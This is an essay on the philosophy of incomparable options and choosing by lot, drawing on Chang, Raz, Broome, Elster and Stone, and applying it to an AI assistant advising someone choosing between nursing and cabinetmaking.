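# Choosing by lot between incomparable options, and what it offers an AI that advises people

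## What it means for options to be incomparable

Choosing by lot means letting a chance device, such as a coin or a die, determine which option to take. The Athenians filled public offices and juries by lot, and the United States used lotteries to distribute land to settlers in the nineteenth century and to select people for military service in the twentieth. Elster (1987) surveyed such cases in a pair of lectures, *Taming Chance*, and found that societies have used lotteries mostly to assign duties and burdens, and that people seldom use them for decisions about their own lives. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that a lottery is a principled way to choose between two good options when nobody can rank them. The question now also applies to AI assistants, because people ask them for advice on such choices and a written answer has to put one option first.

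Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether to pursue a career in nursing (N) or cabinetmaking (C). She would do well at either. Nursing offers steady work and the satisfaction of looking after people, but requires night shifts. Cabinetmaking offers quiet, craft and independence, but an irregular income. Chang (2002) points out in *The Possibility of Parity* that one thing is only ever better than another in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration, so the question "Which is better?" is incomplete until that respect is specified. The covering consideration can be a list of everything that matters to the choice. N might be better for security and worse for independence, but the person is asking which career would be better for her given everything on the list.

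She could find the question hard to answer for several reasons. One career may be better, but she has not yet seen that it is. The two may be equally good, in which case any small advantage to one should tip the choice. She may lack the facts she needs to tell whether one is better or they are equal. A month on a hospital ward and another in a workshop would then bring her closer to an answer. Or N and C may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no further information would rank them. These situations can feel much the same to her, because in each she thinks hard and gets stuck.

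Philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, and keeps "incomparable" for the special case where no positive value relation holds between them. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) did much to start the modern discussion, uses the words interchangeably. In the broad sense, calling N and C incomparable means only that neither is better and they are not equally good, whatever the reason.

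### The small-improvement test

We can tell incomparable options from equal ones by slightly improving one and comparing them again. Suppose N+ is the nursing career with slightly higher pay, say $1,000 more a year, and everything else unchanged.

1. N is not better than C, and C is not better than N.
2. N+ is better than N.
3. N+ is not better than C.
4. Suppose N and C were equally good. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other, so N+ would be better than C.
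5. That contradicts step 3, so N and C were not equally good.

When two equal weights sit on a balance, adding a gram to one side makes that side go down. Likewise, if an extra $1,000 does not make nursing the better career, then N and C were not equally good. The principle in step 4 is hard to deny, and Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, counts it as a principle of logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to R. Duncan Luce, who published it in the 1950s and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raz's example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist, and for whom a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Chang compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary as the slight improvement.

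The argument depends on steps 1 and 3, which report somebody's judgement, and the person who denies that N+ is better than C may simply not know. Chang considers this a powerful objection that earlier defenders of the test had not answered. Her reply starts from a case where ignorance seems impossible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. You don't seem to be missing any fact about how the drinks taste to you. A sceptic can grant this and insist that careers are different, so Chang adds a hiring committee that must decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent in her published work. The members read everything, argue, collect outside opinions and conclude that neither has. They believe they have positive evidence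 for that conclusion. Anyone who thinks they are wrong has to explain why careful people so regularly make the same mistake.

This is more convincing for tea than for nursing. The committee judges work that already exists, whereas the person asking the assistant has to judge thirty years that haven't happened yet. Some of her difficulty is surely ignorance, and an assistant that declared the two careers incomparable after a short exchange would be guessing. Chang's cases do make plausible the weaker claim that knowing all the missing facts would not always show that one option is better.

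Chang also has a version of the test that doesn't require judging any particular pair. Imagine N at every possible salary. At an enormous salary N is better than C, and at a miserable one it is worse. Now suppose that one extra dollar can never turn a nursing career from worse than C into better than C. Then there must be some salary in between at which N is neither better nor worse. N at that salary can't be exactly as good as C, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so one dollar would make the difference. Chang acknowledges that this looks like a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which one hair never makes the difference between bald and not bald, and she tries to show that it isn't one. Her critics think the resemblance reveals what is wrong with the argument.

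### Three readings of the result

For Raz, when neither career is better and the two are not equally good, nothing more can be said about how they compare. There are good reasons for each, and neither set of reasons defeats the other. Whether the person can justifiably choose either one depends on what a justified choice requires. Under the standard that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, she may take either career because no available alternative is better. Optimization, a stricter standard, requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, so neither N nor C passes. Raz accepts the permissive view that if reason supports both, choosing either is justified. She still has to choose, but there is no correct answer for her or the assistant to discover.

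Raz infers that two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang objects that this assumes comparable things must be better, worse or equal, which she calls the Trichotomy Thesis. She argues against it with a chain of small steps. C could be made slightly worse in one respect, say with a draughtier workshop, then slightly worse again, until it became a wretched career in cabinetmaking that was clearly worse than N. N is comparable with that career. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so N must also be comparable with every earlier version, including C itself. But the small-improvement test has ruled out N being better than C, worse than it or equal to it. Chang concludes that a fourth relation holds between them, which she calls being "on a par".

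Parity leaves room for a justified choice between N and C, because comparing them has a result, which Chang thinks such a choice needs. But the result favours neither career, so the person still has to settle which one to take. Chang proposes that the person can commit to one of them and so create a reason that did not exist before. Raz and Chang differ less about advice than their dispute suggests, since an assistant that accepted either view would have no ground for recommending N over C.

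Broome's reading is more deflationary. He too compares two careers and varies the income of one, so the same example applies. If C is held fixed and the nurse's salary varies, N is better at high salaries, C is better at low ones, and in between is a zone where neither claim seems right. On Raz's and Chang's readings, both claims are false throughout that zone. We would naturally expect the zone to have a blurred edge, since it seems absurd that "N is better than C" should change from true to false at exactly $61,402.

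Broome argues that the zone cannot have a blurred edge if both claims are false inside it. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that C is better than N, and not false that N is better than C, then N is better than C. To make this plausible, he imagines having to name a new Canberra suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If you have established that it is false that Wye is greater, and you cannot say the same of Exe, you can give the suburb to Exe without hesitation. Now take a salary on the supposed blurred edge at the top of the zone. C is certainly not better there. If it is unclear whether N is better, then it is not false that N is better, so by the principle N *is* better and the edge is not blurred after all. The zone therefore either has sharp edges or is blurred throughout, with "N is better than C" neither true nor false within it.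 Broome prefers the second view, though he admits that it still leaves a sharp line between salaries where the claim is true and salaries where it is not true. He calls this the lesser of two evils. His later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, again treats the blurred kind as vagueness and nothing else.

If Broome is right, the small-improvement test fails because steps 1 and 3 are not true. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the test fails for this kind of reason, but he also rejects the collapsing principle and offers a counterexample to it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness reading without using the principle. The principle has attracted many counterexamples, but the vagueness reading can survive without it, so Elson's defence helps Broome's conclusion more than his argument.

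On the vagueness reading, part of what the person still has to decide is what she will count as "better". Nothing fixes exactly how much security weighs against independence, and different acceptable weightings rank different careers first. She could adopt a weighting and follow it. In an essay on whether hard cases are vague cases, Chang replies that this misdescribes hard choices, because something still needs resolving after the vagueness is resolved. She calls this the problem of resolutional remainder. A person who stipulates that security counts for 60 per cent might well feel that she has dodged the question.

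It would be a mistake to treat vagueness as a probability. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, illustrates this with a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha, who cares only about himself, will enter it, and somebody will come out. For a small payment now, Alpha can make the person who comes out rich. In one version, he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Williams assigns paying a value of +100 if Alpha survives and −100 if he does not, and assigns refusing +10 and −90. Paying then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 and refusing has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so Alpha should pay. In the other version, there is no fact about whether the person who comes out is Alpha. The four values are the same, but he has no probabilities to multiply them by, so he cannot calculate an expected value. An assistant that told the person "there is a 50 per cent chance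 that nursing is the better career" would make a similar error, because on Broome's view there is no fact about which career is better.

### Where a coin looks harmless

Elster asks when a chooser's reasons leave more than one option open. He calls this indeterminacy and finds three forms of it.

In the simplest form, the options are equally good, either because they are indistinguishable, like two cans of the same tomato soup, or because their differences exactly cancel out. In another form, one option may well be better, but finding out which would take more time and effort than the difference is worth. Two nursing colleges with similar records might be like this. N and C probably are not, because choosing the wrong career would be far worse than spending a few weeks looking into it. The last form is incommensurability, where the chooser cannot make trade-offs between different dimensions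 of value, or cannot attach numerical probabilities to the outcomes. Elster's category is therefore wider than the result of the small-improvement test. It includes both the person who can't weigh craft against security and the person who knows what she wants but has no idea how likely a cabinetmaker is to find customers in ten years.

Tossing a coin between equally good options is hard to object to, because either result is as good as anything else the chooser could have had. If someone adds $1,000 to one option, she no longer needs the coin and takes that option. When one option may be better than the other, the coin may pick the worse one, but tossing is still reasonable if the expected loss is too small to justify further inquiry.

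When two options are incomparable, a lot can be at stake even though neither is better. Nursing (N) and cabinetmaking (C) differ enormously, and if the coin sends her to nursing, she loses everything cabinetmaking offered and nothing in nursing replaces it. A pay rise in nursing (N+) doesn't settle the choice either. She prefers N+ to N, but N+ is not better than C, so any case for tossing a coin between N and C applies equally to N+ and C. Broome is also cautious about tossing a coin between incomparable options. In his Canberra suburb example, he says you should "probably" toss a coin between two equally great Australians, but when neither is greater and they are not equal, he says only that perhaps you should, or perhaps some other procedure would be right.

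Elster writes that we "might as well" use a lottery when reasons run out, but he doesn't claim that rationality or morality requires one. For a person choosing on her own, with no opponent trying to predict her move, he thinks reason sometimes permits a lottery but rarely if ever demands one. His further argument for tossing a coin is about admitting the limits of reason.

### What a lottery is

Stone (2007), in *Conceptualizing Lotteries*, complains that philosophers and social scientists had studied lotteries without rigorously defining them. A workable definition of a lottery is a selection that depends on a chance device outside the chooser's mind. Picking involves no such device. For example, a shopper picks when she takes one of several identical soup cans with no reason to prefer it.

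A lottery among *n* options is fair if each has probability 1/*n*, and weighted if the probabilities differ. Elster mentions Georgia's land lottery of 1832, in which most citizens had one chance but orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families had two. West German medical schools rated applicants on a points system and admitted them with a probability proportional to their points. Weights like these need a common scale, which N and C lack, so it is unclear what could justify choosing between them with 60:40 odds rather than 50:50, or the reverse.

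The device need not be physically random. Elster takes an example from Thomas Gataker, an English writer who published a treatise on lots in 1619. Two travellers agree to follow the next bird that crosses their path. The bird's direction has causes, but the method works as long as neither traveller can predict or influence it. The method fails if one party can influence the event. Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius had his horse meet a mare there beforehand so that it would neigh when it returned.

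A lottery does not remove all of the chooser's discretion. Somebody has to decide to hold it, decide which options are good enough to enter, and match outcomes to options, such as heads for nursing and tails for cabinetmaking. A second coin could do the matching, but somebody would then have to match its sides as well, so, as Elster observes, a person has to just pick at some stage.

Elster also separates lotteries that an individual uses for her own decisions from social lotteries. Much of the literature concerns social lotteries, in which several people want one good or want to avoid one burden. For example, ten patients may need the same kidney, or a village may have to send one soldier. The losers can ask why they lost, and one argument for the lottery is that it gives them an acceptable answer. A lottery over one person's own options has no such losers. If the coin rules out nursing,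 the only person who could regret the result is the one who agreed to toss. So an argument that lotteries treat people fairly does not by itself show that she should toss a coin between N and C. It would be relevant if someone asked the same assistant to recommend a cabinetmaker to hire, because the cabinetmakers it could name want the work.

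## Elster: admitting that reasons have run out

Elster's main argument for drawing lots concerns what a chooser should do once thinking has stopped helping. It would hold even if nobody had a claim to fair treatment.

1. Some choices are indeterminate.
2. In many such choices, looking for a deciding reason costs more than it is likely to yield.
3. People go on looking anyway, and they adjust or invent reasons until one option seems clearly better.
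4. Chance therefore already settles much of what they believe they have settled by reason.
5. Someone who openly uses a chance device in these cases is more honest than someone who claims to have found the answer.

Elster sums up his criticism by saying that "we prefer the rituals of reason" to accepting its limits. On the last pages of the lectures, he calls honesty the basic reason for using lotteries and quotes Samuel Johnson's 1766 letter to James Boswell. Johnson warned that life is too short to spend much of it deliberating about how to spend it. He wrote that people who begin deliberating out of prudence and continue with subtlety must "after long expence of thought, conclude by chance". Preferring one future way of life to another on good grounds, he added, "requires faculties which it has not pleased our Creator to give to us".

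Choosing between nursing (N) and cabinetmaking (C) is choosing between future ways of life, so Johnson's remark fits the person in our example. Even after a year of deliberation, her decision may depend on a bad night's sleep or a chance conversation with a cheerful nurse. But Johnson advised Boswell only to deliberate less. He did not tell him to toss a coin, and that further advice needs a separate argument.

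### Two fit parents

Elster's central example is child custody. He got the idea from Karl O. Moene, who suggested at a research seminar in Oslo in the mid-1980s that a coin might settle custody disputes. In most Western countries, judges must by law decide according to the best interests of the child, and they usually take this to mean finding the fitter parent. Elster sets aside the few cases in which neglect, abuse or a psychiatric disorder makes one parent clearly unfit.

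The remaining cases are like one described in Times Higher Education's *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling* (1999). The mother has a demanding career and a splendid house near good schools, but she sometimes gets on badly with her teenage daughter. The father works part-time and lives modestly, but he has time for the girl and gets on well with her. The girl is undecided.

More evidence might not help the judge in such a case. Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, returns to an argument he first made in 1975. A judge who treated custody as a problem of rational choice would have to predict how the girl's life might go with each parent, estimate the probability of each outcome, and rate the outcomes on one scale of value. Mnookin finds that psychologists still cannot reliably make such long-term predictions. Even if they could, people would still disagree about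 which values to use in ranking the outcomes. Many American states now give judges a list of criteria, but it includes every factor that could matter, and judges must still decide how to weigh them.

If a custody case is indeterminate, tossing a coin is at least permissible. Elster thinks a more decisive argument for the coin is that trying to find out which parent should have custody can harm the child. He does not think expense to the parents or the courts should stop anyone from doing what is best for her, but a contested case usually makes the parents more hostile to each other, and the child suffers for it. An article in Scientific American likewise describes conflict between separating parents as a major cause of lasting psychological damage to children, and unpredictable rulings as encouraging parents to fight.

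A small calculation makes the structure of the argument clearer. Let *D* be how much better off the girl would be with the better parent, *q* the probability that a court would identify that parent, and *c* the harm that the court case would do to her. A coin finds the better parent half the time. The court case is therefore worth having only if

(*q* − ½) × *D* > *c*.

Suppose *D* is 20 and the court would be right 70 per cent of the time. The expected benefit of a court case over a coin toss is then 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the case harms the girl by 5, she is better off with the coin, even though it is more likely to send her to the wrong parent. Even if the court were infallible (*q* = 1), the coin would be better for her if the case harmed her by more than half of *D*. And if the court could do no better than guess, as the indeterminacy argument suggests, any harm from the case would make the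 coin the better choice.

So the argument can work even if it is possible to tell which parent is better, but it depends on an estimate of *c*. Parents who toss a coin may still fight about money or holidays, so *c* includes only the damage that litigation adds to an already painful separation.

Avoiding litigation also doesn't by itself justify tossing a coin, because other quick rules would avoid it just as well. In *Solomonic judgements*, Elster (1989) compares the coin with two of them: a strong presumption in favour of the mother, and a strong presumption in favour of the primary caretaker, who would usually be the mother too. He accepts that either might be preferable in the short or medium term, but argues that there is a case for randomization in the long term. This is a noticeably more modest claim for the coin than the one in the lectures. It is easier to accept for a society in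 which parents share childcare equally. A presumption in favour of mothers would then have lost its rationale, and a primary caretaker would often be hard to identify, but a coin would still give an answer.

Other writers have looked for quick rules that don't involve chance. *Divorce Child Custody Disputes* argues for standards that settle disputes automatically but not arbitrarily. One candidate is the approximation rule, which divides the child's time according to how much care each parent gave before the separation. The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby, in *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, concedes that this rule is often unfair to fathers, who may have done less of the daily care because they were earning the family's income. A coin toss would give both parents the same chance. But Elster can't give this advantage much weight, because he thinks the law is concerned only with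 the good of the child, not with justice between the parents.

Elster states that view plainly in a 2008 interview with Guénard and Landemore, *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*. By then he defended the proposal almost entirely on the grounds that identifying the better parent takes a long time and causes suffering. In a great many cases, he said, it would have been wiser to toss a coin at the outset. He admitted that he had found little support and that the proposal seems absurd to people. He also described a man who phoned a Chicago radio programme to say that he and his wife had applied to adopt a child and had lost in a draw. The man said they felt much happier than if someone had assessed their parenting skills and found them wanting. Elster concluded that in such a case a lottery leaves people's self-respect intact.

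This is in some tension with the lectures, where he rejects the protection of self-esteem as a reason for *introducing* a lottery. In his example, the teacher of a class of fifty randomly lowers one in ten A papers to a B, so that a B no longer proves that the paper was worse. Students who knew that a correct ranking existed would insist on having it. In 1987 Elster held that self-respect can be a welcome by-product of a lottery justified on other grounds. The adoption story is compatible with that, but it shows only that one couple welcomed the by-product. When his interviewers suggested that people mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, Elster agreed that losing custody of one's own child would hurt far more than being refused an adoption. So the caller's relief is weak evidence of how divorcing parents would react to a coin toss.

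### When a lottery is required

Elster permits a lottery in a private choice but does not require one. However, he allows that it may be rational to adopt a general habit of tossing a coin whenever reasons run out, because the habit saves time and effort over many decisions. This makes sense for restaurant menus, but the person torn between N and C will choose a career only a few times in her life, so the habit would save her little.

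Elster reaches a stronger conclusion about social allocation. He again starts by permitting a lottery without requiring it. When several applicants for a good are equally worthy, an official may draw lots, but might also choose the tallest. Elster prefers the lottery because it is simple and mechanical, works for any kind of good, and stands out among the many arbitrary rules that people could otherwise argue about. Height correlates with things the official may not want to reward, such as higher earnings. And if the rule depends on something people can change, they will waste effort changing it. Because lotteries are simple and most other criteria create bad incentives, Elster concludes that lotteries are "rationally prescribed" where reasons run out.

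The incentive argument also applies where reasons have *not* run out. Physical fitness might be the only relevant criterion for military service, and easy to measure, yet an army that selected on fitness would give young men a reason to injure themselves. Elster makes a similar point about medical schools that award points for professional experience, because applicants may spend years collecting them. Choosing jurors at random makes it harder to bribe or threaten them in advance. It also takes discretion away from the officials who would otherwise choose them, who might do favours for friends or take money from outsiders. Elster thinks a less able citizen chosen for office without warning could do less harm than a more able one who knew months beforehand and had time to make corrupt arrangements.

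The same uncertainty discourages useful preparation. In fourteenth-century Florence, officials drew the city's government every two months from bags of names that a committee had approved. Writing in the early fifteenth century, Leonardo Bruni granted that the practice had ended many struggles between candidates, but complained that it put unworthy people in office and removed a motive for good conduct, because nobody had to compete openly and risk his reputation. Elster finds the same problem in a proposal to distribute research grants by lot. Peer review is expensive and unreliable, so a draw among the present applicants might be little worse, but once researchers knew about the draw, different people would apply. Families also don't seem to leave a whole farm to one child chosen at random, although this would give the children equal chances and keep the farm in one piece. Elster suggests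 that this is because no child could prepare to run it.

Which effect is larger depends on how honest people are and how complicated the work is. Elster thinks lotteries probably made sense for the Florentines, whose politics suffered from general distrust, and would do more harm than good in a political system that can count on some public spirit. So even in social cases, an institution should use a lottery only when the waste and corruption it prevents outweigh the effort it discourages.

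This adds little to the case for tossing a coin between N and C, since nobody is competing to be her choice. It matters more when she wants to hire a cabinetmaker. If cabinetmakers learned that an assistant preferred workshops with long, glowing descriptions, they would start writing them. A draw among all competent workshops would remove that incentive, but it would also reduce the reward for being better than competent.

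Elster sums up this part of the lectures by naming indeterminacy, simplicity and incentives as the main arguments for lotteries. He leaves out honesty, but a few pages later he makes it the basic reason. The two statements can be reconciled if we take honesty as the reason to admit that a choice is arbitrary, and simplicity and incentives as the reasons to then settle it by lot. On that reading, honesty contributes less to the case for lotteries than its place at the end of the lectures suggests.

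### Why lotteries are rare

Lotteries have much in their favour, but Elster finds it more interesting that people don't use them often. Courts punish the practice. An English decision of 1665 allowed deadlocked jurors to cast lots instead of going to a retrial, but it lasted only eleven years, and by the eighteenth century casting lots was a serious offence for a jury. In Louisiana, a judicial commission recommended disciplinary action against a city judge who merely gave the appearance of tossing coins. Ordinary people share the aversion. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) found strong opposition to a toss even among people who agreed that no argument was decisive.

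Elster's explanation begins with people's dislike of visible chance. They want a reason to be the immediate cause of what they do. Someone can have an excellent reason for tossing a coin, but the immediate cause of what she does next is how the coin lands. He thinks this is why drawing lots was more common when people believed God determined the result. On that view, the winner had been chosen for a reason, even if nobody knew what it was.

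People also change their view of the options so that the choice no longer looks close. Psychologists had found that after a narrow decision, people rearrange the arguments until the option they took seems clearly superior. Sometimes they do this before deciding, by unconsciously adopting a frame in which one option is clearly better, and then choose it. The woman choosing between N and C might begin to see her decision as one about security, which makes nursing the obvious answer. She may not notice that a month ago she would have given independence as much weight as security.

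Elster reports a then unpublished experiment by Amos Tversky in which people considered two apartments that differed in price and distance from campus. They could take one at once or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. Some saw two good apartments, one cheaper and the other closer. Others saw two rather poor apartments, one of which was both cheaper and closer. More people in the first group kept looking, although their apartments were better. Elster infers that they wanted a clear-cut decision more than they wanted a good apartment. His reading is the more natural one, since the people with poor apartments had more to gain from looking further, but a person torn between two apartments may also hope to learn about her own priorities by seeing a third.

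Fear of regret makes the problem worse. Tossing a coin amounts to admitting that the decision is very close, so later information could easily show that it was wrong. Elster doesn't think that people deliberately adjust their weights to avoid this feeling, because they would remember the old weights. He suggests instead that repeated regret after close decisions gradually trains them to make the adjustment without knowing it. Other people's blame has a similar effect. A general who randomizes his plan of attack to confuse the enemy may be acting rationally, but he will have trouble explaining himself to an inquiry if the attack fails. Parents, too, might accept equal chances before the coin lands and then protest that they never had a fair hearing.

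The result is what Elster calls an "addiction to reason". People keep looking until they find something that looks like a reason, even when they know, or could know, that further inquiry isn't worth the effort. He suspects that Bayesian decision theory, which represents uncertainty by probabilities, owes some of its appeal to this wish for reasons. One can get a definite answer out of total ignorance by treating all outcomes as equally probable, but the answer depends on how one divides them up. If the cabinetmaking business either succeeds or fails, success gets a probability of one half. If the possible outcomes are instead prospering, scraping by and failing, prospering gets one third, though she has learned nothing new.

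### What honesty requires

These findings support the claim that people manufacture reasons, but they give weaker support to the claim that chance really decides. Mnookin worries that a judge with no usable standard will follow gut feeling and unexamined preferences, which may not be random. If many judges shared a prejudice in favour of one kind of parent, custody decisions would lean that way over thousands of cases. Tossing a coin would then remove that bias as well as make the decisions more honest. In a private choice, gut feeling may be worth more. The woman may finally be drawn to nursing by a preference she has not managed to put into words, and a coin toss would ignore it.

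It is also hard to know that reasons have run out, because having no more reasons feels much like being tired. In custody disputes, there is evidence that they have run out which doesn't depend on how any one judge feels. Mnookin's two arguments, about prediction and about values, apply to most disputes between fit parents, though he is explicit that they don't apply to all. Where one placement exposes the child to a substantial risk of serious harm and the other is safe, the case is easy. The woman choosing a career has no comparable body of evidence about herself, and a month on a ward might yet teach her something important. Elster's argument about when further inquiry stops being worthwhile helps a little, because it lets her stop before she is certain that no reason remains. But she still needs a rough estimate of what further inquiry would bring before she undertakes it. A family court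 can base that estimate on how often long investigations improved the outcome in its past cases, whereas she is choosing for the first time.

Having a coin available can make the effort of reasoning look pointless. Elster cites the legal scholar John Coons, who predicted that if courts could impose compromises instead of naming a winner, "more and more cases will begin to seem close", because judges would no longer have the unpleasant task of deciding against a decent person. Lotteries could have the same effect. In *Random Justice*, a book on the use of lots by courts, Duxbury grants that a draw may be the most efficient impartial method where reasoning would be protracted and its results contestable. He also notes that the law generally values reasoning more highly than this kind of efficiency. One practical argument for doing so is that a judge who must write down her reasons has to look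 for some first. An adviser, human or artificial, that could always declare two options incomparable would have an easy but dishonest way to avoid hard questions.

Suppose, though, that the woman has looked carefully and found nothing that favours either career. Honesty then requires her to admit this to herself and to anyone who asks, but she can do so without tossing a coin. She can truthfully say "I had no decisive reason, and I took nursing". An assistant can likewise tell her that it found no reason to rank N above C, and describe what it considered, without drawing lots for her.

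A toss may help her *stay* honest. If she has agreed in advance to follow the coin, she has less reason to search for a way of framing the choice that favors nursing, and afterwards she will find it harder to believe that she chose on the strength of her arguments. This is a sensible precaution for someone who knows she tends to rationalize, but it doesn't establish a general duty to use chance. Elster also could not easily say that taking an option without a reason is dishonest in itself, because she has to do that even to assign heads to one career and tails to the other.

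## Stone: drawing lots instead of picking

Elster leaves the woman free to take nursing (N) over cabinetmaking (C) without a reason, as long as she admits that she had none. She could also toss a coin, and either way she would get a career she has good reason to want. Peter Stone, a political theorist at Trinity College Dublin, has examined such choices in a book and a series of papers. He argues that the method of selection can matter even when no result is better than another, because methods differ in what they allow to influence the result.

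### Four ways to select without a reason

Stone (2014) begins *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* by noting that everything people do has causes, and that these causes are usually reasons. Sometimes, though, the reasons a person knows of do not single out one option, so something else has to cause her choice. Stone identifies four forms of such decision-making. They differ in whether the method tries to track hidden reasons (relevant reasons that she cannot see or put into words) and whether it uses anything outside the chooser.

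| | Uses only the chooser | Uses something outside the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Does not try to track hidden reasons | Picking: she sends off the nursing application because it was on top of the pile. | Randomizing: she tosses a coin, having assigned heads to nursing. |
| Tries to track hidden reasons | Judging: she trusts a feeling that cabinetmaking would suit her, though she can't say why. | Deferring: she does what her aunt, a retired nurse, advises. |

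Judging can be very reliable. Experienced chicken sexers sort day-old chicks by sex at great speed, often without being able to explain how. Stone's bibliography includes a paper on them and a 1929 law review article on the role of hunches in judges' decisions. But a chicken sexer learns from thousands of chicks whose sex somebody later confirms. The woman has had no such training in choosing careers, so she has less reason to trust her feeling. Deferring to her aunt makes sense if the aunt knows something about the work or about her niece that the niece doesn't.

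Someone who asks an AI assistant which career to take, and then follows its answer, is also deferring. Suppose the assistant finds no reason to favour either career and answers "nursing". That answer is a pick, but she defers to it believing it reflects reasons she couldn't see. Drawing lots wouldn't correct her belief unless the assistant also told her about the draw.

If a hidden reason ranks N and C, and she or somebody she knows can track it, judging or deferring will serve her better than tossing a coin. If N and C really are incomparable, no hidden reason ranks them, and only picking and randomizing are left. Because she can't be certain which situation she is in, she should probably toss a coin only after hunches and advisers, as well as arguments, have failed to settle the choice.

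Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, and concludes that under the right circumstances it is just as desirable as choosing for a reason. Any advantage of tossing a coin over picking must therefore come from something more than the lack of a reason to prefer one option.

### From two dates to the supermarket shelf

The problem is much older than Stone. Champagne (2015) recounts in *Don't Be an Ass* that the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali imagined a man faced with two equally tempting dates, and concluded that people must be able to differentiate between similar things. In the later European version, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. Leibniz denied that anyone is ever in this position, because he thought perceptions too small to notice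 always tip the will one way, so there is always a prevailing reason.

Otto Neurath, an economist and later a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, treated the problem as a practical one in a 1913 essay. He took his title from Descartes, who had compared people who must act under uncertainty to travellers lost in a forest. Descartes said they should choose a direction and keep to it, even if they have no reason to prefer it. He thought this advice applied to practical life and not to science. Howard's *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge* explains that Neurath disagreed, because he believed that logic and evidence never fully determine which scientific theory to accept. Stöltzner's *Otto Neurath 1913–1915* gives the example of the wave and particle theories of light, which often seemed equally probable between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

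Neurath called whatever settles such a choice an auxiliary motive. Howard stresses that Neurath said "motive" and not "reason". *The Political Leeway in Policymaking* (Erspamer 2024) quotes Neurath's requirement that it have "nothing to do with the concrete aims in question". Neurath counted omens, prophecies, the advice of powerful people and majority votes as auxiliary motives, but thought that drawing lots was the purest form. Drawing lots adds nothing to the considerations for and against the options. Someone who consults an omen usually believes that it reveals which option is better, and so mistakes the auxiliary motive for a reason. Neurath called the refusal to admit that reasoning has limits "pseudo-rationalism", and Elster's complaint about the rituals of reason is a close descendant of that criticism. *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (Stöltzner 2001) adds that Neurath objected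 to the resources people waste by refusing to toss a coin.

Neurath's category covers both following a powerful person's advice, which looks like deferring in Stone's table, and drawing lots, which is randomizing. He later widened it further. Howard reports that social and political values became prominent among the auxiliary motives in Neurath's mature work, and that Neurath wanted people to debate them openly. A value differs from a coin because people can argue about it and it may favour one option. If the woman decides that she wants her work to serve the sick, she has a reason to choose nursing and no longer needs to draw lots. Neurath conceded that lotteries lack political legitimacy, which may help explain why he moved towards values.

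Nicholas Rescher's essay "Choice without Preference" (1959–60) revived Buridan's problem for modern philosophers and recommended random selection as the reasonable response. *Decision-Time for the Donkey*, a blog post about the essay, objects that Rescher never defines "preference". This matters here because a person without a preference may be indifferent between two options or unable to rank them, two cases that the small-improvement test separates.

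Stone's vocabulary comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's "Picking and Choosing" (1977), which reserves "choosing" for selections that a preference explains and "picking" for selections between options that the agent values equally. Its standard examples come from supermarket shelves. Champagne thinks the options can be two identical tins of soup or a tin of soup and a banana, as long as the person desires each equally. This works only if some common measure of desire makes the tin and the banana equal. N and C have no such measure, so a theory of picking tins can't simply be extended to careers. Ullmann-Margalit wrote separately about "big" decisions, under the heading of "opting".

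Philosophers also disagree about what happens when somebody picks. Elster suggested that a feature with no bearing on value, such as being easier to see, may cause a shopper to take one tin over another. Champagne objects that this turns picking back into choosing, and prefers to accept that people have a basic power to pick. Stone's distinction between causes and reasons seems to answer the objection. Sunlight on a label can cause a shopper to reach for one tin without being a reason to prefer the soup inside. Champagne also mentions that firms spend heavily to have their products placed in conspicuous spots. They would have little reason to do so if picks had no causes they could exploit, and this is the best clue to how a coin might be useful.

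### How much the matching problem concedes

Elster observed that every lottery involves a pick, because somebody has to match the options to the sides of the coin or the faces of the die. The coin may therefore seem only to hide the picking at an earlier stage.

A short calculation shows why it does more than that. Let *p* be the probability that the coin lands heads, and let *m* be the probability that she assigns heads to nursing. If the matching and the toss are independent, the probability that she ends up in nursing is

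*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*).

With a fair coin, *p* is ½ and the result is ½ for every value of *m*. Even if she always puts nursing on heads, because it came to mind first or because she secretly hopes for it, its chance is still ½. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time but the matching is fair, so that *m* is ½, the chance of nursing is again ½. Only one of the two steps needs to be fair. If both are biased, someone who knows that the coin favours heads and wants nursing to win can raise its chance to 60 per cent by putting it on heads.

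So the pick is harmless as long as whoever matches the options to the results can't predict the toss or change the match afterwards. Elster describes a class in which ten of twenty pupils can receive some good. The teacher goes down the alphabetical list with a patternless sequence of ten zeros and ten ones. If the teacher chose that sequence from many others instead of drawing it at random, the pupils might still suspect favouritism, because the teacher could have looked first at who would benefit. For lotteries that rely on natural events, such as which way a bird flies, Elster suggests that one person propose the event and the other decide which result goes with which action, as when one child cuts the cake and the other takes the first slice.

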